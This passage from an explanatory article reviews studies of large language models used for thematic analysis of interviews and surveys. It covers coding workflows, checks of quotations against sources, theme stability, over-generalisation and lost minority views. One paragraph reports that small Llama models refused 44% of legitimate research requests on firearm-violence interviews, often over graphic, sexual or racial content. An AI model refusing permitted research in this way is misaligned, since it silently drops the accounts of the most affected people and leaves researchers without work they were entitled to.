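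Results differed with longer material and newer models. In *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Bai and Finkelstein (2026) used 48 interviews from three studies of home exercise programmes. The patients had interstitial lung disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. The researchers tested three models in five workflows and compared the themes with those of the original human analysts.

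They measured the match by cosine similarity. A separate program turns the text of each theme into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The table shows the similarity averaged over the three studies, followed by the range in the number of themes. The human analysts had 7, 10 and 6 themes.

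| Workflow before theme generation | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code each transcript separately | 0.858; 6–11 themes | 0.868; 12–15 | 0.883; 21–23 |
| The same, then merge the codes in four groups | 0.853; 7–8 | 0.867; 9–12 | 0.880; 20–27 |
| The same, then merge the results again | 0.847; 4–6 | 0.855; 10–17 | 0.889; 13–16 |
| Code each transcript separately, then merge all the codes at once | 0.857; 4–5 | 0.858; 7–14 | 0.885; 13–17 |
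| Code all the transcripts in one conversation | 0.863; 3–4 | 0.865; 7–9 | 0.888; 11–13 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of workflow. Opus scored 0.024 to 0.042 higher than Gemini in every row, while changing the workflow moved a single model's average by at most 0.016. These differences are small, but the scores also span a narrow range. For one human theme about monitoring heart rate during exercise, the matching model themes scored 0.89 to 0.96, while themes on other subjects, such as learning to use the equipment, still scored 0.75 to 0.80. Bai and Finkelstein ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

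The score is also poor at detecting lost themes. When Gemini coded all 17 lung-disease interviews in one conversation, it produced three themes where the human analysts had seven, yet this was its best similarity score for that study, at 0.866. The scoring method matches every leftover human theme to the nearest model theme, and a broad theme is fairly close to many narrower ones. A reviewer given those three themes would have much less to work with than the score suggests.

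Detail was lost when the models received all the transcripts together because they produced fewer codes in total. Gemini produced about ten codes per conversation whether it received one transcript of roughly 1,000 words or a whole study of 17,000, even though the prompt told it to find as many relevant codes as possible. As a result, it produced 185 codes for the lung-disease study when it worked through the transcripts one at a time, but only ten when it received them all together. GPT-5.2 had a similar ceiling of about 25 codes. Opus adjusted its number of codes more to the length of the input, but its total still fell from 395 to 60.

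This ceiling is a strong practical reason to code long material in pieces. It may not be a fixed property of the models, since the researchers used the public web interfaces, where Gemini had no extended thinking mode. All five workflows kept theme generation separate from coding, so none reproduces the single prompt that Jowsey and colleagues used.

### A prompt for the bus survey

If the bus company had 10,000 answers, it could begin with a coding prompt like the one below. The left column contains the prompt, and the right column shows the error each instruction is meant to prevent.

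| Prompt | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| "Below are 50 answers to the question 'What would make you use the bus more often?' Each answer starts with an ID." | Overlooked answers in a long input |
| "List every separate point in each answer. A point can be a problem, a request, something the person likes, or a statement that nothing needs to change." | A search for complaints only, which would drop "Fares are OK" |
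| "Give each point a code of two to eight words. Keep details such as times, places and injuries." | Vague codes such as "service issues" |
| "Next to each code, copy the exact words it is based on." | Codes with no basis in the answer |
| "If an answer contains no point, write 'none'. If you cannot tell what it means, write 'unclear'." | Codes forced onto answers that do not support them |
| "Do not combine codes or group them into themes." | Merging before anyone has seen the detail |
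| "Return a table with the columns ID, code and quotation. Include every ID at least once." | Skipped answers, and output that a program cannot read |

The instruction to copy exact words has the clearest history. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) developed a coding prompt over eight versions, testing it with o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 interviews with software engineers. Early versions produced overly broad codes and invented passages. The researchers then required a verbatim quotation with its interview and line number, and compared the excerpts with the transcripts. This comparison is essential because a model can invent a line number as easily as a quotation. It may also attribute a genuine quotation to the wrong speaker.

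In a blind comparison, four evaluators preferred the model's codes to human ones 61% of the time. One evaluator chose the model's codes in 20 of 23 cases and another in 10 of 24, so readers may disagree about whether a prompt produces good codes.

A fixed format makes omissions easier to find. Martinez Montes and colleagues tried five combinations of models for generating themes and excluded those that left out interviews or lacked a clear structure. If the output had one row per ID, a short program could detect a missing interview. Models differ in how well they keep to a format. In Bai and Finkelstein's study, Gemini 3 Pro used 12 different formats across 48 coding conversations, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 reliably followed the requested one.

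Neutral wording matters because a model may find whatever the prompt implies is in the data. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 experiments with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The word "codes" often led the models to discuss coded language such as slang, so the researchers switched to "themes" in most of their prompts. They also left the study protocol out of the prompt to keep the models from taking themes from it.

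Assigning the model a role seems to matter less. Switching the role from "a Black anthropologist" to "an African American Studies anthropologist" changed the share of relevant codes by 0.4 percentage points. Dhanoa and colleagues got similar output from Copilot whether they told it to act as an education scientist, a qualitative researcher or a healthcare professional.

The example prompt doesn't specify a number of themes because that decision belongs to a later stage. A limit prevents sprawl, such as the 27 themes Opus produced in one run. *SFT-TA* (2025), which automates inductive analysis, goes further and tells the model to generate exactly 12. But an exact number forces the model to merge distinct concerns if the material contains 15, and encourages padding if it contains eight. For the bus survey, a safer instruction would be "Propose up to 20 candidate themes", which leaves the final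 merge to a person.

Letting the model answer "none" also helps at the theme stage. Bai and Finkelstein required the model to place every code in exactly one theme. This rule stops codes from disappearing, but it can force a code into a theme where it doesn't belong. If the bus company's model had to place "no shelter" somewhere, it might choose Reliability, and nobody would notice the poor fit. If the model lists unplaced codes separately, a person can review them. The length of that list also needs checking, since the model could use it for any code that is hard to place.

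Batching helps most when researchers pool the codes before generating themes. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded material from 31 participants in four batches. The researchers then pooled the codes and generated themes from the full set. If they had generated themes within each batch, a concern that one person in each batch raised could have looked negligible every time, even though four participants shared it.

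Zhu and colleagues found that how they divided the text mattered far more than how they described the interviewees. The 1B model captured 32 percentage points more of the human analysts' codes when given short question-and-answer passages than when given whole transcripts. Specifying that the survivors were Black men added one point. But the short passages also led to as many as 16,000 codes in a single experiment, far too many for a person to review. The researchers used a clustering program to merge the codes from the best run of each model. These runs captured all 11 of the human analysts' final codes before merging, but only four afterwards.

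### Running the same prompt again

A team that runs its pipeline once cannot tell which themes would have come up on another run. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet six times each, at a temperature of 0.7, on one interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Average kappa between runs was 0.91 for Gemini, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude, all "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

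The themes themselves were less stable. Gemini had six "consensus" themes, defined as those appearing in at least half of its runs, but none appeared in all six runs. Two appeared in five runs, and the other four in three or four. This is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.91, because when a theme appears in three of six runs, nine of the 15 possible pairs of runs include one run with the theme and one without it. The counts for individual themes are easier to interpret. For example, a theme about Internal Family Systems, a type of psychotherapy, appeared in five of GPT-4o's six runs but only three of Gemini's, so anyone who ran Gemini once had an even chance of missing it.

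Jain and colleagues run the analysis repeatedly and discard themes that appear in fewer than half of the runs. This removes one-off inventions, but it could also remove a real concern that the model reports only occasionally. Stein and colleagues instead used repeated runs to give the researchers more options, which is better for finding unknown concerns. The bus company could put every theme from every run on the longlist, with the number of runs that produced it, and have someone check the evidence for the rare ones. Yi and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis on different random samples of the material, which would help identify themes that depend on a handful of people.

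### Errors that instructions do not prevent

In the experiments on firearm violence, the Llama models refused an average of 44% of requests, even though the prompts described the work as research. Graphic accounts of injuries were the most common reason. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were central to the original study, and a racial slur almost always led to a refusal, even when the speaker had not meant it as an insult.

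The refusal rate barely correlated with the quality scores, so a team looking only at those scores would not have known how much was missing. These were small models from 2024, and a current model may refuse far less. Counting the inputs that return no output is still worthwhile, because the accounts left out may be those of the people with the most distressing experiences.

A wrong interpretation is harder to catch than a missing one. Bai and Finkelstein used a program to check every reference from a merged code to its source codes, and found them all valid for all three models. The check showed that the source codes existed, but not that they belonged together. In the bus survey, a model could give answer 7 the code "driver left too early" and quote the exact words "Driver pulled off before I sat down". The ID, the quotation and the format would all be correct, and a later stage could reasonably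 file the code under Reliability. The company would then count a passenger's fall as a complaint about the timetable.

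## Checking quotations against the source

Because a code can misread a genuine quotation, as with answer 7 of the bus survey, quote verification needs three separate tests:

- The words exist in the source.
- The right person said them.
- They support the code or theme they illustrate.

Software can do most of the first test, and the second if the transcript has reliable speaker labels. The third needs someone to read the passage in context.

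The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC wrote for AI answers about the news, sets the standard that even a partial quotation should match the source exactly and be attributed to the correct speaker. It distinguishes invented quotations, altered quotations, wrong speakers and poor signposting, such as missing quotation marks.

### A matching procedure

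A team with hundreds of quotations could check them like this:

1. **Ask for exact words.** The prompt requires a verbatim quotation and the ID of the input or transcript segment.
2. **Standardise the text.** A program ignores differences in capitals, spacing and the style of quotation marks.
3. **Search for an exact match.** The program looks in the cited input first and then in all the others. A match found only elsewhere suggests a wrong ID.
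4. **Search for an approximate match.** For each quotation still missing, the program finds the most similar passage and shows the two side by side. If nothing is similar, the team treats the quotation as invented.
5. **Check the speaker.** The program looks up who spoke the matching passage and flags interviewers and wrong names.
6. **Read the context.** A person reads the passage, the question before it and the next few sentences, then decides whether it supports the theme.
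7. **Record each test separately.** An invented quotation and a misfiled one need different remedies.

The first step, asking the model for verbatim quotations, is easy to get wrong. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for "key quotes or phrases" from patients with cancer. A test on 20 online comments showed that this wording allowed paraphrases, which were hard to verify, so the researchers changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations. Even then, a model may alter punctuation, contractions or a few words, as McCammon (2025) points out in *TimeStampEval*.

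Approximate matching deals with these changes. One common method counts the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions, $d$, that turns text $a$ into text $b$, and divides it by the length of the longer text:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

If a passenger says "I don't feel safe on the last bus" and the model quotes this as "I feel safe on the last bus", the meaning is reversed, but only six of 33 characters are deleted and the similarity is 0.82. In a real case from De Paoli's rerun with GPT-4o, a practitioner complained about a lack of childcare for parents attending group therapy, and the model cut 14 words from the middle of the quotation without marking the gap. The shortened version, which ended "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", loses a mention of school holidays but keeps the main point, yet its similarity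 to the original is only about 0.64.

The score measures how much of the text changed, so no threshold can separate harmless edits from harmful ones, and someone has to look at the differences. De Paoli regards the cut as ordinary tightening and notes that the original researchers also trimmed this passage. That is fair, although a published version should mark the omission.

Jowsey and colleagues did their approximate matching by hand. They searched for each whole quotation, then for key words and runs of three consecutive words. They classed a quotation as modified if some words had changed but the message had not, which can be hard to judge. In one of their examples, Copilot quoted a statement that traffic-light labels were the best way to communicate the nutritional content of processed foods. The original sentence attributed this finding to a 2014 study in New Zealand that compared four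 kinds of label on a selection of foods, and omitting that context makes one study's result read like an established fact.

A model can help with altered quotations if a program first narrows the search. McCammon used a text-matching program to pick out short passages from transcripts of the US Congress, then a model to find the quotations within them. Across six Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, this was 4 to 50 percentage points more accurate than giving the model the whole transcript. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 95% to 100% of quotations that were not there. For exact quotations, McCammon recommends an ordinary text search without a model.

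Checking who said a quotation is only as reliable as the transcript's speaker labels. If automatic transcription assigns an interviewer's remark to a participant, the program will not detect the error. Translated quotations need a different check, because an English quotation cannot match an Arabic transcript. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Health System Readiness for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, a study in Saudi Arabia, a professional translator reviewed the English versions of Arabic quotations. The English versions were also translated back into Arabic and compared with the originals.

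### A genuine quotation under the wrong theme

Suppose the bus company interviews a passenger who says, "People say the late bus isn't safe. I've never had any trouble on it." A model files "the late bus isn't safe" under the theme "Passengers feel unsafe at night". The words are exact and the passenger did say them, so the quotation passes the first two tests. It fails the third because the passenger was repeating other people's opinion to disagree with it.

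A model can also misinterpret a well-chosen quotation. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of health services, the model and the researchers sometimes selected the same quotations, but the model often overgeneralised what they meant. The researchers went back to the transcripts for context, and did so more quickly because the output listed the source interview.

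Interviewees can sometimes do this test themselves. *Norwegian food system actors' perspectives on participating in a cross-sector research partnership* reports sending quotations and transcripts to 13 of the people it quotes, to make sure the quotations represented their views. This is impossible with an anonymous survey, and participants can confirm only what they meant, not whether others agree.

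### One focus group, three tools and two people

*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) checked quotations as part of a broader comparison between models and people. It used the 12,172-word transcript of one two-hour focus group, held in July 2025, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool to support physical activity.

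Three tools analysed it in October 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a set of prompts that runs on ChatGPT. Two human analysts did the same tasks without seeing the models' output. The researchers judged the tools and the analysts against coding agreed by a panel of three experts.

In the deductive task, each coder made 1,240 decisions about whether each of ten codes applied to each of 124 segments. The models agreed with the panel on 93.5% of these decisions, and the people agreed with it on 92.7%. Kappa averaged 0.34 for both groups.

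Because the panel applied a code in only 7.8% of its decisions, a coder who flagged nothing would have scored 92.2%, more than one of the two human analysts. Hill and colleagues based their formal test on another measure, Gwet's AC1, which differs from kappa only in how it estimates agreement by chance:

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of decisions in which a code applies, averaged over the two coders. The models averaged 0.93 and the people 0.92. All three tools passed the test of non-inferiority, which meant showing that they scored no more than 0.03 below the human average. For a coder who flagged nothing, $\pi$ would be 0.039 and AC1 would be

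$$\frac{0.922 - 0.075}{1 - 0.075} \approx 0.92$$

That equals the human average, so passing this test is weak evidence of good coding. The equal kappas and similar recall (which the paper calls sensitivity) are better evidence that the models and people performed similarly. The models found 30% of the panel's codes, and the people found 34%.

The panel's own agreement was 99% before the third expert settled any disputes. But the second expert reviewed the first expert's coding instead of starting from scratch, so this figure doesn't show that two experts working separately would agree as closely.

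For the inductive task, the panel produced 14 codes, and a researcher rated how well each analysis matched them on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.07, QualiGPT 3.93 and Claude 3.64, while the two people averaged 4.07 and 3.64. Only ChatGPT-5 met the non-inferiority standard, which allowed a shortfall of half a point. Claude matched one of the people and QualiGPT beat the human average, so they probably missed the standard more because there were few ratings than because their work was poor.

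The averages also hide some large gaps. Claude scored 1 on fragmented care, and QualiGPT scored 1 on harm from generic advice. The models tended to describe a lack of personal care as a fault in the system, while the human analysts focused on relationships and feelings. The models also emphasized AI more, even in passages that seemed to have little to do with it.

### Three error rates for the same output

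The coding rules required a verbatim quotation and a segment ID for every code, and prohibited coding the researchers' own speech. A researcher then checked all 168 segments the three tools cited in the inductive task.

| | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments cited | 34 | 55 | 79 |
| Full match | 31 | 45 | 71 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 |
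| Researcher's speech | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Strict hallucination rate | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Expanded hallucination rate | 2.9% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Comprehensive error rate | 8.8% | 18.2% | 10.1% |

The error rate for the same output depends on what counts as an error. The strict rate includes only segments with no match and averages 1.2% across the tools. The expanded rate also includes researchers' speech and averages 8.6%. The comprehensive rate adds partial matches and averages 12.4%.

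Even the strict rate covers more than invented quotations. A full match had to agree with the transcript and support the code, so a "no match" could be a fabrication or a genuine quotation placed under the wrong code. Separate results for the three tests would have distinguished these cases.

Of the 21 errors, 14 were codes attached to the facilitators' speech, although the transcript clearly labelled each speaker. Hill and colleagues consider these errors less dangerous than unsupported evidence. That is true if someone removes them, but otherwise the synthesis could present the facilitators' description of their own proposal as something patients asked for.

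These are also the easiest errors to catch, because a program can look up the speaker for each segment ID. Rejecting the 14 segments would leave seven errors among 154, or 4.5%. Deleting the facilitators' speech before the analysis would also prevent the problem, but an answer such as "Yes, that would help" makes no sense without the question. It is better to keep the questions in the transcript and reject any code that cites them.

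These results come from one conversation. ChatGPT-5 had no unmatched quotations, but it cited only 34 segments, a result compatible with a true unmatched rate of up to about 8%. AI in health care is widely discussed, so the models may have reproduced familiar arguments more easily than they would on a local or more emotional topic. Both human analysts came from the same university as the panel. Hill and colleagues did not measure how long verification took, so the study cannot show whether the models saved time overall.

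A team can rely less on a single published test by running a small test of its own. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026), which cites Hill and colleagues, describes a project with five discussion groups. The researchers compared the model's extracts with an independent human analysis for two groups, found that they largely overlapped, and only then used the model for the other three.

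### Invented, altered and misattributed quotations

Other studies also show how much the error rate depends on the set-up. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract passages from interviews with 20 healthcare workers who had tried a stress-reduction programme. Of its 417 excerpts, 11 (2.6%) contained only the interviewer's words. Another five omitted filler words such as "um" without marking the omission.

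The researchers then gave GPT-4o access to material on Braun and Clarke's method and kept the prompts the same. This time, 68 of its 251 excerpts (27%) were summaries rather than quotations. The added material may have led the model to interpret when it should have copied, though one comparison cannot establish that. Searching the source for the exact text of each excerpt would have caught these summaries.

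AI assistants make similar mistakes when answering questions about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. The EBU and BBC found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. Because some answers contained several quotations, these per-answer rates are not directly comparable with a rate per excerpt.

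Some altered quotations kept the meaning but changed the tone. When a union leader said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts", Perplexity changed the phrase to "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", when a Ukrainian minister had said it. Searching the source for those words alone would not have caught this error, because the words do appear there.

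Copilot's low rate in the news study contrasts with the 57.5% that Jowsey and colleagues measured in interview data. The two studies used different versions, tasks and definitions, so neither figure is a general error rate for Copilot.

A definition of hallucination can leave out quotations. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) counts a statement as hallucinated if its theme is absent from the transcript or conflicts with the transcript's meaning, or if a search finds no supporting passage with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. This search is a reasonable way to find evidence for a theme but a poor way to check exact words. It looks for similar meaning, so it might find support for an invented quotation on a subject the interviewee did discuss.

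### Claims drawn from several documents

Claims without quotation marks, such as "Participants worried about cost", are harder to check than quotations because they combine several sources and may not appear in any single passage.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to list the points about a given subtopic in sets of two to ten documents. The main points of each set were already known, and a listed point counted as hallucinated if it matched none of them. Up to 45% of the models' output was hallucinated for news articles and up to 75% for conversations.

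The researchers then read more than 700 of the models' points. Most errors were points that were off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. Outright fabrications made up less than 9% of the errors in news summaries, so the 75% figure does not mean the models invented three quarters of what they wrote.

Some of the other errors matter more in qualitative research than in a news summary. The models sometimes turned one person's opinion into a general claim. When the prompt limited news summaries to points that appeared in more than one document, between 59% and 67% of the errors were points from only one. An equivalent mistake in the bus survey would be writing "passengers reported broken ramps" when only one passenger had.

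Belem and colleagues also asked about subtopics the documents never discussed and told the models to reply "No insights found" in those cases. GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in up to 79%. These models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the test is easy to repeat. For example, the bus company could ask its model to summarise what passengers think of the on-board wifi, which nobody mentioned.

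A team can make combined claims checkable by requiring a list of input IDs after each claim. A program can count the distinct people on the list, and a reviewer can read the inputs to check whether each person made the point. *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) presents a tool that supports this kind of check by storing each coding decision with the text it is based on.

### Accurate quotations can still be unrepresentative

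For the only dataset in Jowsey and colleagues' experiment where Copilot fabricated nothing, the researchers counted quotations from just five of the 15 interviews. The quotations alone would not have revealed that ten people were missing.

A different selection of quotations may be just as good. Only 20 of the 273 quotations that GPT-4o extracted in De Paoli's rerun also appeared in the original researchers' paper, and De Paoli rightly treats selection as the analyst's choice. But a program that checks quotations one at a time cannot assess that choice. It would pass three complaints about bus fares without checking whether the selection left out answer 11, where someone wrote that the fares were OK, or answer 9, about a wheelchair ramp that had failed twice.

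## Reviewing the themes for what is missing or flattened

A list of themes can mislead people even when every quotation is exact and every statement about the inputs is true. Researchers find five errors of this kind when they compare models' themes with people's. An analysis can omit a rare concern, combine two opposed views into one theme, state a theme so generally that nothing could contradict it, record what people said but lose what they implied, or turn one person's experience into a problem with a system. A reviewer has to go back to the inputs to find these errors, because the themes contain no false statements.

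### Concerns that drop out

*Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compared two analyses of interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that commonly causes incontinence. The women spoke for about an hour each in local languages, and both analyses used English translations. Six researchers from Uganda and the United States developed a codebook over three rounds. One of them later put the same transcripts through Versa, a secure university tool that runs on GPT-4o.

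Working without the codebook, Versa produced 39 codes, compared with the researchers' 54. Thirty-five codes matched, so 19 human codes had no counterpart. Versa took about 2.5 hours to produce codes and a written analysis, while the researchers took about 15. But it analysed each transcript in a separate session and then condensed the 17 analyses into one, with no criteria for what to keep. Pechilis and colleagues acknowledge that this last step may have lost or reweighted information.

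The gap was wider in *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), in which four medical students discussed software that simulates patient encounters. GPT-4o produced no equivalent for 21 of the 49 human codes. It did well on codes about the features students wanted added, but missed most of those about the clinical skills they had practised and how the software differed from a real clinic. Someone planning a course from the model's codes alone would therefore learn little about which skills the students had practised.

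Parkington and colleagues compared themes as well as codes in their interviews with healthcare workers. People produced nine themes and GPT-4o produced six. Three of the human themes were missing from the model's output, whether or not it was given added material on method. GPT-4o selected no part of 190 (44%) of the 428 passages that people selected.

A possible reason is that GPT-4o reached saturation, the point at which no new codes appear, after only 15 to 20 transcripts. The human analyst had to read all 99 to reach it for some subjects, such as how realistic the virtual-reality simulation felt. Parkington and colleagues count early saturation as a gain in efficiency, but it could equally mean that the model was fitting new remarks into codes it already had.

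A model that leaves out a code the human coders found may not have missed a real finding. In the fistula and medical-education studies, people who had done the human coding also judged how well the model matched it. Neither study had a second human team, whose codes might also have differed from the first team's.

*In your own words* (2026) looked for omissions without using a human codebook as the standard. A program had sorted people's descriptions of their identities into up to 32 themes. The researchers then read 100 responses on each aspect of identity and noted recurring ideas that the themes had missed. Most of these ideas appeared in 1% to 10% of responses. For example, 9% of the responses about gender mentioned sexual orientation and 4% mentioned race. Limiting the number of themes makes ideas this uncommon easy to miss, even though 4% of a 10,000-person survey would be 400 people.

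### Themes too general to be wrong

Versa's themes for the experience of living with fistula were "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact". The researchers' themes included "urinary incontinence while sleeping", "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred". Anyone who knew the research question could have written Versa's themes before the first interview. When Pechilis and colleagues gave Versa the human codebook, it produced "physical symptoms and impact", "emotional distress" and "coping mechanisms", which are only slightly better. Instructing Versa to state a finding in each theme name might have helped, but they did not test this.

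One way to spot an empty theme is to imagine an answer that would contradict it. In the bus survey, no answer could contradict "Hours of service", but a passenger who finds the last bus late enough would contradict "Buses stop too early for people who work evenings".

General language can also remove practical detail. Many of the women mentioned "digging" or carrying a "jerrycan" when they described their days. Versa's analyses left out both terms and referred to physical activity instead. That is accurate but less useful to someone writing advice on what to avoid after surgery.

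Claims about findings can become too broad in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on research abstracts and articles, collecting 4,900 summaries. They looked for three changes:

- The summary drops a quantity, so "three of twelve passengers found the fare too high" becomes "passengers find the fare too high".
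- It moves a result from the past tense to the present, as though it still holds and holds for everyone.
- It turns a finding into advice, such as "the company should cut fares".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad statement of this kind. ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one in 65 cases after a simple request, and in 80 after a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models broadened claims least. In summaries of full articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models as for expert human writers.

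These models date from early 2025 or before, and scientific abstracts differ from interviews. Some of the broader claims may also have been justified, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the source, not whether the evidence supported them. Still, a reviewer can look for the same three changes in any theme description, and the results give little reason to rely on a prompt that only asks for accuracy.

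### Implied meaning and personal experience

In one interview about fistula, a woman recalled people telling her that she would never heal and was meant to die. Versa quoted this but left out the next sentence, in which she said she had asked herself whether to take her own life. A reviewer would have to read the transcript to find that sentence, the one that matters most to anyone planning care after surgery.

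Meaning also gets lost when a remark depends on what came before it. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, a student described how the simulated encounter ended while she was explaining her diagnosis. In her next turn, she laughed and said she had only been explaining that the patient was having a heart attack. People applied the code "prematurely ended encounter" to both turns, but GPT-4o applied it only to the first. The model also treated some suggestions for new features as things students had already experienced. Giving the model the surrounding turns did not fully solve these problems.

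Martinez Montes and colleagues had four evaluators rate model-generated codes on eight criteria, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The balance between surface and implied meaning got the lowest average, 2.59, but the model was instructed to do "semantic" coding, which covers what people say explicitly, so the low score partly reflects the instructions. The model's explanations for choosing each passage got the highest average, 3.21. The evaluators warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was, which is a good reason to read the passage before the explanation.

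The August 2026 study *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* examined whether such differences follow a pattern in human-robot interaction (HRI) research. It used interviews from an earlier experiment in which 31 disabled university students tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. An education researcher and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each analysed the interviews, following the same six phases of reflexive thematic analysis.

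To see whether the two analyses grouped the same remarks together, the researchers used adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{MI - E[MI]}{\max(H_U, H_V) - E[MI]}$$

Here $MI$ measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, $E[MI]$ is the $MI$ expected by chance, and $H_U$ and $H_V$ measure how much information each grouping contains. As with kappa, 0 means the groupings agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they are identical. The score was 0.23 for both themes and subthemes, so the groupings overlapped but differed a great deal. Claude spread the remarks that the human analyst had placed under "power dynamics" across three themes.

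The researchers then examined six codes. One student worried that robots might have hidden agendas "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code mentioned ableism, which is prejudice against disabled people, but Claude's code, "Concern about AI bias and discrimination", did not. Another student, who has anxiety, found the robot's hand movements overwhelming. Claude coded this as "overwhelming for anxious users", which turns one person's account into a claim about a group. Both of Claude's codes were among the three that best matched the human codes by cosine similarity, so a similarity score would not have flagged them.

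The researchers conclude that the differences are systematic, but six pairs of codes cannot establish that. They chose the three most similar and three least similar pairs, and one researcher rated them all. Some of the ratings are also debatable. A third student said the robot had listened "like as a sounding board" and then wished it would help write an essay. The human coded this remark as "Sense of being listened to", and Claude coded it as "Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing". The researchers believe that Claude erased the student's main concern. But the student did ask for practical help, although not with email, so each code captures only part of the remark.

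Other studies provide better evidence of a pattern. Parkington and colleagues found that people gave more weight to emotional distress and personal circumstances, while GPT-4o gave more to systems and procedures. Hill and colleagues saw a similar shift in the three tools they tested. Either emphasis might be reasonable, but a health service that wanted to know how its staff were coping would learn less from a theme about procedures.

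### Minority views and disagreements

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised public opinion. The researchers first trained a separate model to judge summaries, using ratings from 4,500 people. To examine minority views, they collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. The judge model then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

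Every model represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used a program to find unusual answers, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

The two definitions of a minority picked out almost entirely different people. A participant who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data felt unusual, although many others said much the same. Someone who argued that tariffs could restart conversations about race did not feel unusual. A team that checks for only one kind of minority will therefore miss most of the other.

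The bias is consistent but modest. On the human raters' five-point scale, a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point and a gap of 0.02 is less than 0.2. Any short summary will cover common views better than rare ones, and the benchmark had no human-written summaries to show how much of the gap is avoidable. But even where the average gap is small, a summary could have left out some opinions completely.

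A summary can cover every topic people raised and still hide that they disagreed. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing. GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen-14B could summarise these disagreements reasonably well from the reviews alone, but other models were less reliable.

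Results were more stable when the researchers separated combining the opinions from writing the summary. A model first recorded each critic's verdict on each aspect. A formula then chose the overall set of verdicts, $\omega$, that was closest to the critics' own sets, $K_1$ to $K_n$:

$$D(\omega) = f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the overall verdicts and one critic's, $f$ combines those distances, and the formula picks the $\omega$ with the smallest $D$. A model put the result into words only after this step. This makes the treatment of conflict visible, but the outcome still depends on the formula. If $f$ adds the distances, the yes-or-no verdict closest to the critics' on any single aspect is the majority's.

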